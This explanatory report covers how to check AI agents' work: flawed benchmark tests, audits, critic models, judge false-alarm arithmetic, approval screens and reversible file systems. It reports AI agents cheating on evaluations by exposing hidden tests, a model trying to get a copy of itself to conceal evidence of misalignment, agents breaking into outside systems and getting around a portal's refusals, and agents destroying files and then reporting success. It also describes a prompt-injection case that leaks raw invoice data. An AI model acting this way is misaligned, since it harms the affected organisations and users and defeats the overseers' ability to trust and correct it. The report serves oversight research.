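Current agents are much stronger, so the 11% is of historical interest. But tests still cover only what someone thought to test, and passing them is weak evidence that a project would want the code. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written fixes as they would any pull request, without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

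Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but fell short of the project's code quality standards, and an auditor who only needs working software might accept them. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers' reviews were also an imperfect measure. METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The estimate of one half already accounts for this.

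### Correct fixes that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required an implementation detail that the description didn't specify. One test imports a function named "get_annotation", which isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions that weren't in the description.

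OpenAI chose these tasks because a model kept failing them, so the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the other 362.

The audit also found models that passed because they had seen the answer during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered a parameter from the software's release notes, and the tests required that parameter.

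OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks judged 249 broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that cover too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers saw this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

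Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, automated the search for tests that are too strict. Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and rated how far the tests went beyond the description. A task counted as flagged only if both models flagged it. In a trial, this method flagged 89% of the tasks whose tests human auditors had found too strict and 4% of those known to be fine. On the full benchmarks, it flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public part of SWE-bench Pro.

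To check the flags on SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 fixes that had failed them, and 61% passed. Looser tests also let more wrong fixes through, so some of those that passed may be wrong. When Claude had to loosen tests on tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes passed. The 4% false-alarm rate may also be too low, because the tasks known to be fine were those that at least 90% of the leading agents had solved.

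Benchmark tests are unusually prone to this flaw because developers wrote them to confirm one particular fix, but a company's audit can have it too. If the shop's audit requires every refund email to contain the sentence "Your refund is on its way", it will flag an agent that tells the customer the same thing in other words.

### Scoring a run that cheated

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

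GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, it used code concealed in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The result therefore depends on how METR counts the runs with cheating.

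| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, as METR usually scores them | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks most useful for measuring a long time horizon, which is why the interval is so wide.

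Checking only the end state would have counted the cheating runs as successes. Likewise, if the shop only matched refunds to orders, an agent could create a false order to match an improper refund, so the audit also needs its rules about actions.

Rules for judging a run need to take account of its task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Copying defeats the purpose of a benchmark, but an engineer repairing a login page would be sensible to look up how a colleague had solved the same problem.

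Even with good rules, an audit counts only the cheating it detects. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because that suggested OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed to misbehave much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI shared incidents with METR in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions because of that review.

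### Self-checking or an independent reviewer

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking an agent's work. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions and decides when its work is finished. In 13 of the 17, the agent checked its own work, prompted by an instruction at the start, reminders along the way, or a demand to check again when it tried to finish. In the other four, a separate model, called a critic, examined the work before it was accepted and returned its findings to the agent for repair.

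The critic started with the task but not the agent's conversation. It could run its own tests in the agent's working environment but could not change the work. The same fairly cheap model, Qwen3.7-Plus, served as the critic for all seven coding models. Zhang and colleagues ran each coding model three times on about 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and about 30 from Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line. Without any added check, the models solved about 71% of the SWE-bench tasks and 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks.

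| Check | Gain on Terminal-Bench (points) | Gain on SWE-bench Verified (points) | Cost relative to no added check (Terminal-Bench; SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08; 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the run | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12; 0.85–0.89 |
| Self-check at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76; 1.48–1.56 if the harness rejects the first submission |
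| Independent critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25; 1.00–1.04 |

The best self-check nearly matched the best critic on SWE-bench Verified, but it raised the cost by about 50%, while the critics raised it by at most 4%. Self-checking could also spoil good work. One agent, asked to recheck a system that publishes files from several branches of a code base, pushed test content to those branches, left it there and failed the task.

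The critics also did best on 18 visual and interactive tasks, such as building a playable game. Human raters compared each result with one made without added checks and preferred the critic's version more often than the other, by 13.2 to 23.8 percentage points depending on the design. For the self-checking designs, the difference ranged from −3.2 to +2.7 points.

Two of the four critics received only the task and the agent's changes, and the other two also received the transcript. The transcript helped on Terminal-Bench, where the critics with it gained 8.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 5.9 and 6.9 for those without it. On SWE-bench Verified, neither group consistently did better, and on the visual tasks the critics without the transcript did better. Because reading transcripts raised the critic's own cost by 29% to 43%, Zhang and colleagues recommend giving it only the task and the changes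 by default.

That advice suits work that people will judge by the finished product. Someone auditing refunds or looking for cheating still needs the transcript, because the main reason to read one is to notice when an agent reached the right result by a forbidden route. The benchmarks gave no credit for noticing this, so they couldn't measure how much transcripts help with it.

More review improved accuracy slightly on Terminal-Bench. Accuracy was 62.7% with one critic's review, 65.8% with four independent critics at 1.33 times the total cost, and 66.1% with four successive rounds by one critic.

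The gains behind these averages varied widely between models. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi-K2.7-Code gained 13.8 to 20.7 points from a critic. Without Kimi, the average gain from the weakest critic design on that benchmark falls from 3.9 points to 1.9. The study also judged fixes by SWE-bench Verified's own tests, in which OpenAI found flaws. Because the study measured how much the work improved, it doesn't give the critics' miss or false-alarm rates, which an auditor needs to interpret a flag.

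### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. How often its flags are right depends on how common bad runs are. The example below uses 1,000 runs.

| | Half the runs are bad | 2% of the runs are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 500 | 20 |
| Bad runs flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Sound runs flagged | 50 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 16% |
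| Bad runs among those passed | 50 of 500 | 2 of 884 |

With *p* for the error rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

*p*(1 − *m*) / (*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is small, nearly all runs are sound, and even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than there are bad runs. If 2% of runs are bad, this judge would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1.8% for half its flags to be correct. If it caught every bad run but kept the 10% false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags would rise only from 16% to 17%.

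A judge that is usually wrong when it raises a flag can still be useful. Someone at the shop could read the 116 flagged runs instead of all 1,000 and find 18 of the 20 bad ones. But the shop can't automatically reverse every flagged refund, because five times out of six it would be taking money back from a customer who was owed it. The person reading the flagged runs may also start to skim, because most of them are false alarms.

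A developer who tests a judge on equal numbers of good and bad runs can easily overestimate how often its flags will be right in use. The flags will be right 90% of the time in the test but 16% of the time in use, where bad runs are rarer, even though the judge's miss and false-alarm rates haven't changed.

### Citation checkers at realistic error rates

After an outside audit found fabricated citations in 53 papers accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, scientific conferences began to screen submissions automatically for such citations. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested automatic checkers on 2,526 references, some real and some with planted or previously documented errors. The errors included titles that don't exist and authors swapped between papers.

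| Checker | Invented references caught | Real references flagged | Flags that are right if 2% are invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |

The last column applies the formula above to the measured rates. Kim and colleagues consider 2% a realistic share of invented references. At that rate, Gemini's flags are more reliable than those of any other independent checker they tested, though Gemini misses more than half of the invented references. Claude Opus 4.7 catches nearly twice as many, but people would have to check about three times as many flags. A conference might therefore prefer Claude if it has plenty of reviewers and Gemini if it has few.

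The models caught more errors when they could look up references in databases, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 also raised about 3.4 times as many false alarms. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, and every database lacks some real papers. Papers published after a model's training data ends also caused false alarms. GPT-5.1 flagged 41.1% of the real references in the main test and 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025.

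Using two stages reduced false alarms. A rule-based program settled the clear cases, and a language model with database access examined only the rest. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the second stage, this method caught 99.0% of the invented references and flagged 3.7% of the real ones. If 2% of references were invented, about 35% of its flags would be right. Kim and colleagues treat this performance as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the test, so the method may do worse on errors that neither covers.

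They also found that the ranking of the checkers depends on the definition of an error. A reference that names the wrong conference for a real paper is inaccurate, but not everyone would call it invented, and conferences haven't agreed on whether it is.

### Blind spots that author and judge share

A second judge could remove false alarms. Suppose another model with the same error rates re-examines the 116 flagged runs from the worked example, and the two models make their mistakes independently. It would confirm about 16 of the 18 bad runs and about 10 of the 98 sound ones, so 62% of the remaining flags would be right. But the pair would miss 19% of the bad runs instead of 10%. If the second model makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it confirms all 116 flags, including the 98 false alarms.

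Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that even models from different companies share many mistakes. Over both parts of their trial, Claude wrongly flagged 6 of the 157 tasks known to be fine, and GPT flagged all 6 too. GPT flagged 18% of the 157 tasks overall, so if its mistakes had been independent of Claude's, it would have flagged about one of those six. Adding GPT therefore removed none of Claude's false alarms, although adding Claude removed most of GPT's. Six tasks is a small sample, and some of them may have had overly strict tests that the earlier human annotators overlooked.

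The same problem arises when an agent tests its own code. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, an agent had to write a search pattern for dates in log entries that also contained an internet address. Its pattern missed dates that came before the address, and its own tests didn't reveal this. The critic tried such an entry and showed that the pattern failed, and the agent then corrected it.

Another agent translated a program from COBOL into Python. Its own checks passed, but the critic tried a calculation that went below zero and found that the new program wrote a minus sign where the old one wrote none. The agent and the critic were both Qwen models, so a fresh start and the ability to run code can help even when the two are closely related. Every critic in the study had both advantages, so the study can't show how much each contributed. It also can't show how much more a critic from another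 company would find.

When the critic runs the code and produces a log entry on which the pattern fails, anyone can repeat the test, so nobody has to trust the critic's judgement as they would with a second opinion. But the critic still has to think of the right case, so a clean result shows only that the cases it tried worked.

### Claims that lose their "unverified" label

A judge may also go wrong because the record it receives leaves something out. Long transcripts take a lot of work to read, so developers often have a model summarise them or store short notes for later stages. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) studied what happens when a summary keeps a claim but drops the warning that nobody has checked it. Suppose the refund agent notes that a manager approved an exception, "according to the customer, not verified". If the summary reads "a manager approved an exception", the auditor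 can't tell from it that the approval was never verified.

Hu wrote 40 risky requests, such as giving a contractor access to company data, and asked 11 models to approve or refuse them. Each request came with a note that the action was authorised. Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% of the requests when the note was marked as unverified and 60% when it was unmarked. For Qwen2.5-14B the figures were 9% and 98%, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash 6% and 98.5%. The warning had no effect on some models, including Mistral-7B, which approved every request even when the note was marked.

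Ordinary processing could remove the mark's meaning. Summarising models dropped it in 10% to 13% of their outputs, and models that compressed notes for storage dropped it in 36% to 90%. When Hu passed the requests through a summariser and then a memory stage, the three models making the final decision approved 57% to 81% of the risky requests. They approved at most 5% when they saw the mark.

Keeping the mark also led the same three models to refuse 47% to 100% of the harmless requests, whereas they refused none after the mark had disappeared. They responded to the warning itself but didn't use it to tell risky requests from safe ones. Telling judges to reject unverified authorisation helped with some models, while others remained easy to mislead or refused legitimate requests.

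Hu's remedy is to store a claim's status as structured data attached to the claim, so that rewriting the text doesn't erase it. An auditor could also check the original record for any claim that decides the case. In the refund example, that record would be the manager's actual approval.

Most of the models in the study were small, and newer ones may handle the warnings better. The study also tested judgments of single requests before execution. But someone who audits finished runs from summaries depends on the same kind of handoff, and using a different model as the judge doesn't help if the summary omits the warning.

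### Measuring a judge before relying on it

People can find a judge's misses by reading a random sample of the runs it passed, but this is slow. With the judge from the worked example, only 2 in 884 passed runs are bad, so people would have to read about 1,300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Planting errors and checking whether the judge catches them is much faster.

Researchers could test how much a judge's independence matters by having several models complete the same tasks and then having each model judge every run, including its own, both with and without the ability to execute code. If models miss more errors in their own runs than other models miss in those same runs, they have the same blind spots when judging as when doing the task. If that gap closes once the judges can execute code, a company could keep a single model and spend its money on better tests.

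The tasks should include some that an agent can complete by a forbidden route, so that the study also measures how much reading the transcript helps a judge. Several experts would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an error, then label each run without seeing the judges' verdicts. One expert per run wouldn't be enough, given that METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human fixes that their own projects had merged.

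## Checking each step or the whole run: what is seen, and when

An accurate check can still fail if it covers too little of the run or comes too late. Someone who approves the third of twenty actions can stop that action, but can't see the seventeen to come and may not know how the first two relate to it. An auditor can read all twenty together, but only after the agent has sent any emails and made any payments. Which weakness matters more depends on whether the harm is visible in a single step and whether anyone can undo it.

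### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, which lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send email and approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name doesn't show that the file contains raw rows. A reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, although sending the file breaks the user's instruction.

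Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a payment to a banned account, is visible in the request itself. A more careful reviewer can catch more local violations, but the evidence of a cumulative one is in earlier steps. The full log includes that evidence, but the reviewer still has to find the two entries that matter.

Their alternative, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, does that work for the reviewer. Software outside the agent records each tool call and tracks which files went into which. When the agent writes a new file, the ledger lists everything the agent drew on as a possible source, so the raw invoice rows stay on record as a source of report.csv. Before an action with outside consequences, the screen quotes the user's original restriction and lists the exact tool, file and recipient. It then states the combined effect, in this case that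 the email would send the auditor an attachment that comes from raw invoice rows. The reviewer can open the log entries behind that statement and must judge whether the effect breaks the restriction.

To test the design, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests.

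| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and the full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts arranged as a ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

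Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. After adjustment, arranging the same facts as a ledger lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the arrangement may have made no difference. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the log and the same number with the ledger. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved a quarter of all harmful requests, which fits the readiness to approve overreach in Yan's experiment. They may do worse in ordinary use, where harmful requests are much rarer than the one in two here.

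In Hossain and colleagues' study, the software behind the ledger could also block actions by itself. Without blocking, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs that contained an attack. Blocking reduced these counts to 6 and 7. It also led to four fewer completed tasks per model in 120 harmless runs.

In another test, the software checked 80 actions that would each have completed a cumulative violation. It caught 69 with the full record and 16 without the accumulated history. The test used scripted variants of 16 attack patterns, so the exact numbers may not carry over to real attacks, but the large gap suggests that a check limited to the current step will miss most cumulative violations.

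A check before an action can therefore cover every earlier step, provided the record is complete. With parts of the record missing, the software caught 51 of the 80, and blocking every uncertain case cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. A check before an action also can't take account of later steps. An agent might give a contractor access to an empty folder, which does no harm until the agent copies the invoices there. The check then has to come at the copying step, which looks like routine file work.

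### When several small checks beat one large one

If checking one step is too narrow and checking everything is too hard, a reviewer might check several parts. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when this is enough, using the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier tests the claims of a powerful prover by questioning it.

Their running example is a conference schedule that a language model claims is free of conflicts. The organiser turns the claim into a complete list of requirements, such as that speaker Lee's two sessions don't overlap. She then draws one at random and checks the times against the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, at least one requirement fails, so with 100 requirements each draw has at least a 1% chance of finding a failure. She rejects the schedule at the first failure and accepts it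 after enough passes.

Let *d* be the chance that a correctly performed check exposes a faulty claim, and *r* the chance that the reviewer performs it correctly. In the worst case, a check that the reviewer gets wrong lets the fault through, so a faulty claim survives *n* checks with a probability of at most

(1 − *r* × *d*)^*n*.

A sound claim can fail too. The model may cite the wrong record, or the reviewer may misread the right one. If the model supplies usable evidence with probability *a*, a sound claim survives *n* checks with a probability of at least

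(*a* × *r*)^*n*.

Both numbers shrink as *n* grows, because each extra check is another chance to expose a faulty claim or to reject a sound one by accident.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc illustrate the balance with a product of two matrices (tables of numbers). A reviewer can redo the whole multiplication or run a quick test with random numbers that exposes a wrong product at least half the time. They assume the reviewer gets the full multiplication right 93.8% of the time and each quick test right about 99.1% of the time, and that the model's answers are usable in 99% of the quick tests. The review should accept a faulty product at most 5% of the time and reject a sound one at most 10% of the time. The rows for four and six tests in the table below extend their example, with the same reliability per test.

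| Review | Chance of accepting a faulty product, at most | Chance of rejecting a sound product, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Four quick tests | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Five quick tests | 3.3% | 8.9% |
| Six quick tests | 1.6% | 10.6% |

Five quick tests are the only option that meets both limits. The reviewer makes fewer mistakes across all five than in the full multiplication because each test is so much easier. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, both of its error rates would fall to 3.4%, and it would meet both limits too.

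Small checks also lose their advantage when each one covers very little. For the schedule with 100 requirements, a reviewer who performs 90% of checks correctly would need more than 300 checks to keep the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%. That reviewer has practically no chance of getting 300 checks in a row right, so the method would offer no assurance that a sound schedule is accepted.

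Nobody has measured these reliabilities in people. In Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's simulations, a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the reviewer, with no prescribed checks to perform. On a test of science questions, it accepted 6% to 9% of the wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended. On a harder exam, where Sonnet answered normally, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged but only 25% of the right ones. A reviewer who can't perform the checks gains little from asking more questions.

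The formula also shows why approving every step of the invoice run would not help. Each step looks acceptable on its own, so *d* is zero and the fault has a 100% chance of surviving, however many steps the reviewer examines. To catch the fault, the reviewer needs a list that includes a requirement about the result, such as "the attachment contains only totals".

Longer runs also produce more false alarms. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of benign actions. If its mistakes were independent, a run of 100 benign actions would have a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block, and a rule that rejects a run at the first block would reject a third of these good runs. Anthropic avoids this by returning the refusal to the agent with the reason, so that the agent can try a safer approach. After three refusals in a row or twenty in total, the system stops the agent and brings in a person, or ends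 the run if nobody is available.

### How long incidents went unnoticed

A complete audit may still come too late to limit the damage. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during internal research and testing. OpenAI described the largest case in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and Anadolu Agency (2026) covered Anthropic's disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The last column of the table is partly inferred, on the reasoning that a system's owner can close off access but can't take back what an agent has already read.

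| Event | When it happened | When it came to light | What people could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent reached non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August and told the government on 10 September | The agency could close the portal and delete a test file, but not reverse the reading of files |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | OpenAI could contain the agents, but not reverse the intrusion |
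| Anthropic's models breached three outside organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | The organisations could close off access, but not reverse the intrusions |

The dates are not all comparable. Anthropic disclosed the incident at most about four months after the first breach, but a company may discover an incident well before announcing it.

The Medicare case has the most detailed timeline. OpenAI had assigned the agent to research public spending on medicine. The breach occurred in the early hours of 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), according to emails and text messages that an Australian minister released on 23 November, reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, took the portal offline 88 days later, on 15 September. OpenAI took up to 54 of those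 days to record the breach and another 29 to notify the agency, which closed the portal 5 days after that. OpenAI had sent the notification to an inbox for tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later.

OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", and the exposed material included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

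OpenAI kept records of its agents' runs but began the review that found the breach only after the Hugging Face attack in July, so much of the delay had little to do with auditing as a method. An automatic audit at the end of the run might have flagged the breach the same day, but only if the auditor recognised the problem. A same-day warning would have come too late to stop the agent from reading the files, but the agency could have closed the portal in June.

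A check during the run might have prevented the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had refused the agent's requests and the agent had found a way around the refusals. A monitor shown those refusals would have had a reason to stop the agent, but one shown only a later request might not have.

The owner of the affected system can't be relied on to notice either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted more of the facts, and that it had learned to inform people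 even with partial information. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents and was still searching about 50 petabytes of data, which cost over $500,000 a day.

### What collections of failures can show

Incidents on people's own computers are smaller but much more numerous. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, gathered 290 public reports of AI agents misusing their access to files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Most (205) were problem reports on GitHub. Confirmed harm is described in 158 of the reports, while 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 point out a weakness without showing harm. An AI agent did much of the labelling, and the researchers reviewed its work.

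Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports. In 31 reports, a few of them also among the 80, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Those users could check the action before it ran but, like the reviewer of report.csv, lacked the evidence to judge it.

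Zhong and colleagues then examined the consequences in the 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, excluding unknown values. The loss was at least partly permanent in 40% of cases, took considerable effort to repair in 29%, and was easy to repair in 31%. In 68%, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so its closing message would have misled an auditor. The harm extended beyond the project's folder in 42%, and a project's version history can't restore files it doesn't track.

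Anthropic keeps an internal log of similar incidents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third, an agent tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to a model taking more initiative than the user intended. In another example, adapted from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Here a single action is enough to reveal the harm, as long as the checker also sees the user's request.

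Neither collection includes the number of runs in which such damage could have occurred, so neither can give an error rate or show which way of working is safer. For example, if the 80 reports came from two million sessions with automatic approval and the 31 from 200,000 sessions with prompts (both session counts are invented), the rates would be 40 and 155 reports per million sessions, and prompts would look almost four times as dangerous. If the session counts were swapped, automatic approval would look about 26 times as dangerous. Claude Code's 97 reports and Codex's 61 may likewise reflect little more than how many people use each.

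The reports are also a skewed sample. People are more likely to write about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, so permanent losses probably make up less than 40% of all damage. In 83% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed at once. The share is probably lower for damage in general, because people can't report damage they never notice. Checks that worked are missing too, since someone who refuses an agent's harmful request has little to report.

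OpenAI's search through its stored runs could yield an incident rate if the company published the number of runs along with the number of incidents. Without that rate, the collections are most useful for showing what can go wrong and which remedies would have covered it.

### Keeping effects reversible until someone has looked

One remedy is to hold back a run's effects until it ends. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that does this on a personal computer. The agent works with what look like the real files, but the originals stay unchanged until the user reviews and accepts the changes. YoloFS also saves the state after every command, so the agent can inspect what a command did and reverse it.

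In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the damage looked to the agent like part of the job, but the changes were still on hold for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but needed less input from the user with it. Eleven tasks is a small sample, and the final review protects users only if they spot the unwanted change among the wanted ones.

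A pull request does the same for code, and the shop could do it for refunds. Its agent could queue refunds during the day, and the shop could audit the completed runs in the evening and pay the refunds that pass. The auditor would see each full run before any money moved, but customers would wait a few hours longer.

Some changes have to go live before anyone can judge their effects. A company can release such a change to a small group first, as Anthropic does with its own employees. This limits how many people a fault can harm, but a small group, like a small sample of runs, may not reveal rare faults.

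Backups allow later repair if the agent can't alter them and someone notices the damage while a clean copy still exists. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git, the most common version-control program, keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete or overwrite. If a company kept backups for 30 days and took as long to find the damage as OpenAI took to record the Medicare breach, it would have no clean copy left.

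Some actions need a check beforehand because they can't be undone. Restoring a backup, for example, doesn't make leaked information secret again. If a person approved only the irreversible actions, and these made up 0.8% of the total as in Anthropic's sample, a run of 100 actions would need less than one approval on average. Claude Code's automatic mode works similarly, but uses a classifier model instead of a person. Edits inside the project skip the classifier because the user can review them through version control, while shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere generally go through it.

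Irreversible actions are hard to recognise. In the Medicare case, reading files was the part nobody could reverse, yet many systems let agents read without asking. YoloFS therefore sets its rules by file, not by command. If any program the agent runs tries to open a private key, YoloFS blocks it and asks the user.

Holding an action for approval is also a good time to show the reviewer the history. When the invoice agent asks to email report.csv, it has done most of its work, but the file hasn't left the company. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software block the clear violations at that point and send a person the cases it can't settle, with a note of what evidence is missing. An agent that answers customers in a live chat leaves little time for this, because each message takes effect as soon as the customer reads it. A fast automatic check may be the only kind possible before those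 messages are sent.

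## What each option costs and which checks can be skipped

The choice between human review, an audit and no check depends on miss rates, what each check costs, how much loss occurs before the audit, and how much work a company can leave unchecked.

### The same 1,000 runs under each option

Suppose a company's agent completes 1,000 runs a day, 4% of them are wrong, and each error costs $200. A human reviewer spends ten minutes on each run, at a cost of $10, and misses 30% of the errors. An automated audit costs $0.50 a run, misses 25% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct runs. Investigating each flag costs another $10. By the time the audit finds an error, 40% of the loss has occurred, and the company can prevent or recover the rest.

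| Daily cost | Unchecked | Human review | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the runs | $0 | $10,000 | $500 |
| Resolving 78 flags | $0 | $0 | $780 |
| Errors that nobody catches | $8,000 | $2,400 | $2,000 |
| Loss before the audit catches the others | $0 | $0 | $2,400 |
| **Total** | **$8,000** | **$12,400** | **$5,680** |
| Total if an error costs $2,000 | $80,000 | $34,000 | $45,280 |
| Total if an error costs $200 and nothing can be undone | $8,000 | $12,400 | $9,280 |

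As before, *p* is the error rate, *m* the miss rate, *f* the false-alarm rate, *L* the loss per error and *c* the cost of one check. Let *r* be the cost of resolving a flag and *d* the share of the loss that occurs before the audit finds the error. The average cost per run is

- unchecked: *pL*
- human review: *c* + *pmL*
- audit: *c* + *r*(*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*) + *pL*(*m* + (1 − *m*)*d*).

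With the numbers above, the audit costs $0.50 + $0.78 + $4.40 = $5.68 per run.

Which option is cheapest depends most directly on the loss per error. Accepting the work unchecked is cheapest when an error loses the company less than about $71. The audit is cheapest between $71 and about $872, and human review is cheapest above that.

The cheapest option also depends on the error rate. If each error costs $200, the audit costs more than it saves when fewer than about 1.2% of runs are wrong, and human review is the cheapest option only when more than about 16% are.

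How early the audit finds errors can reverse the result at either cost per error. At $200 per error, the audit is worth having if it finds errors before about 79% of the loss has occurred. At $2,000, it would beat human review if it found them before about 21% of the loss had occurred. If the company held back every effect until the audit was finished, *d* would be zero and the total cost at $2,000 per error would fall to $21,280, plus the cost of the delay.

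When nothing can be undone, an audit is more expensive than no check, because it adds $1,280 a day and saves nothing. But this assumes nobody learns from the audit. If the company used the findings to cut the error rate from 4% to 3%, the daily total would be $7,210, which is less than the $8,000 it would lose without a check.

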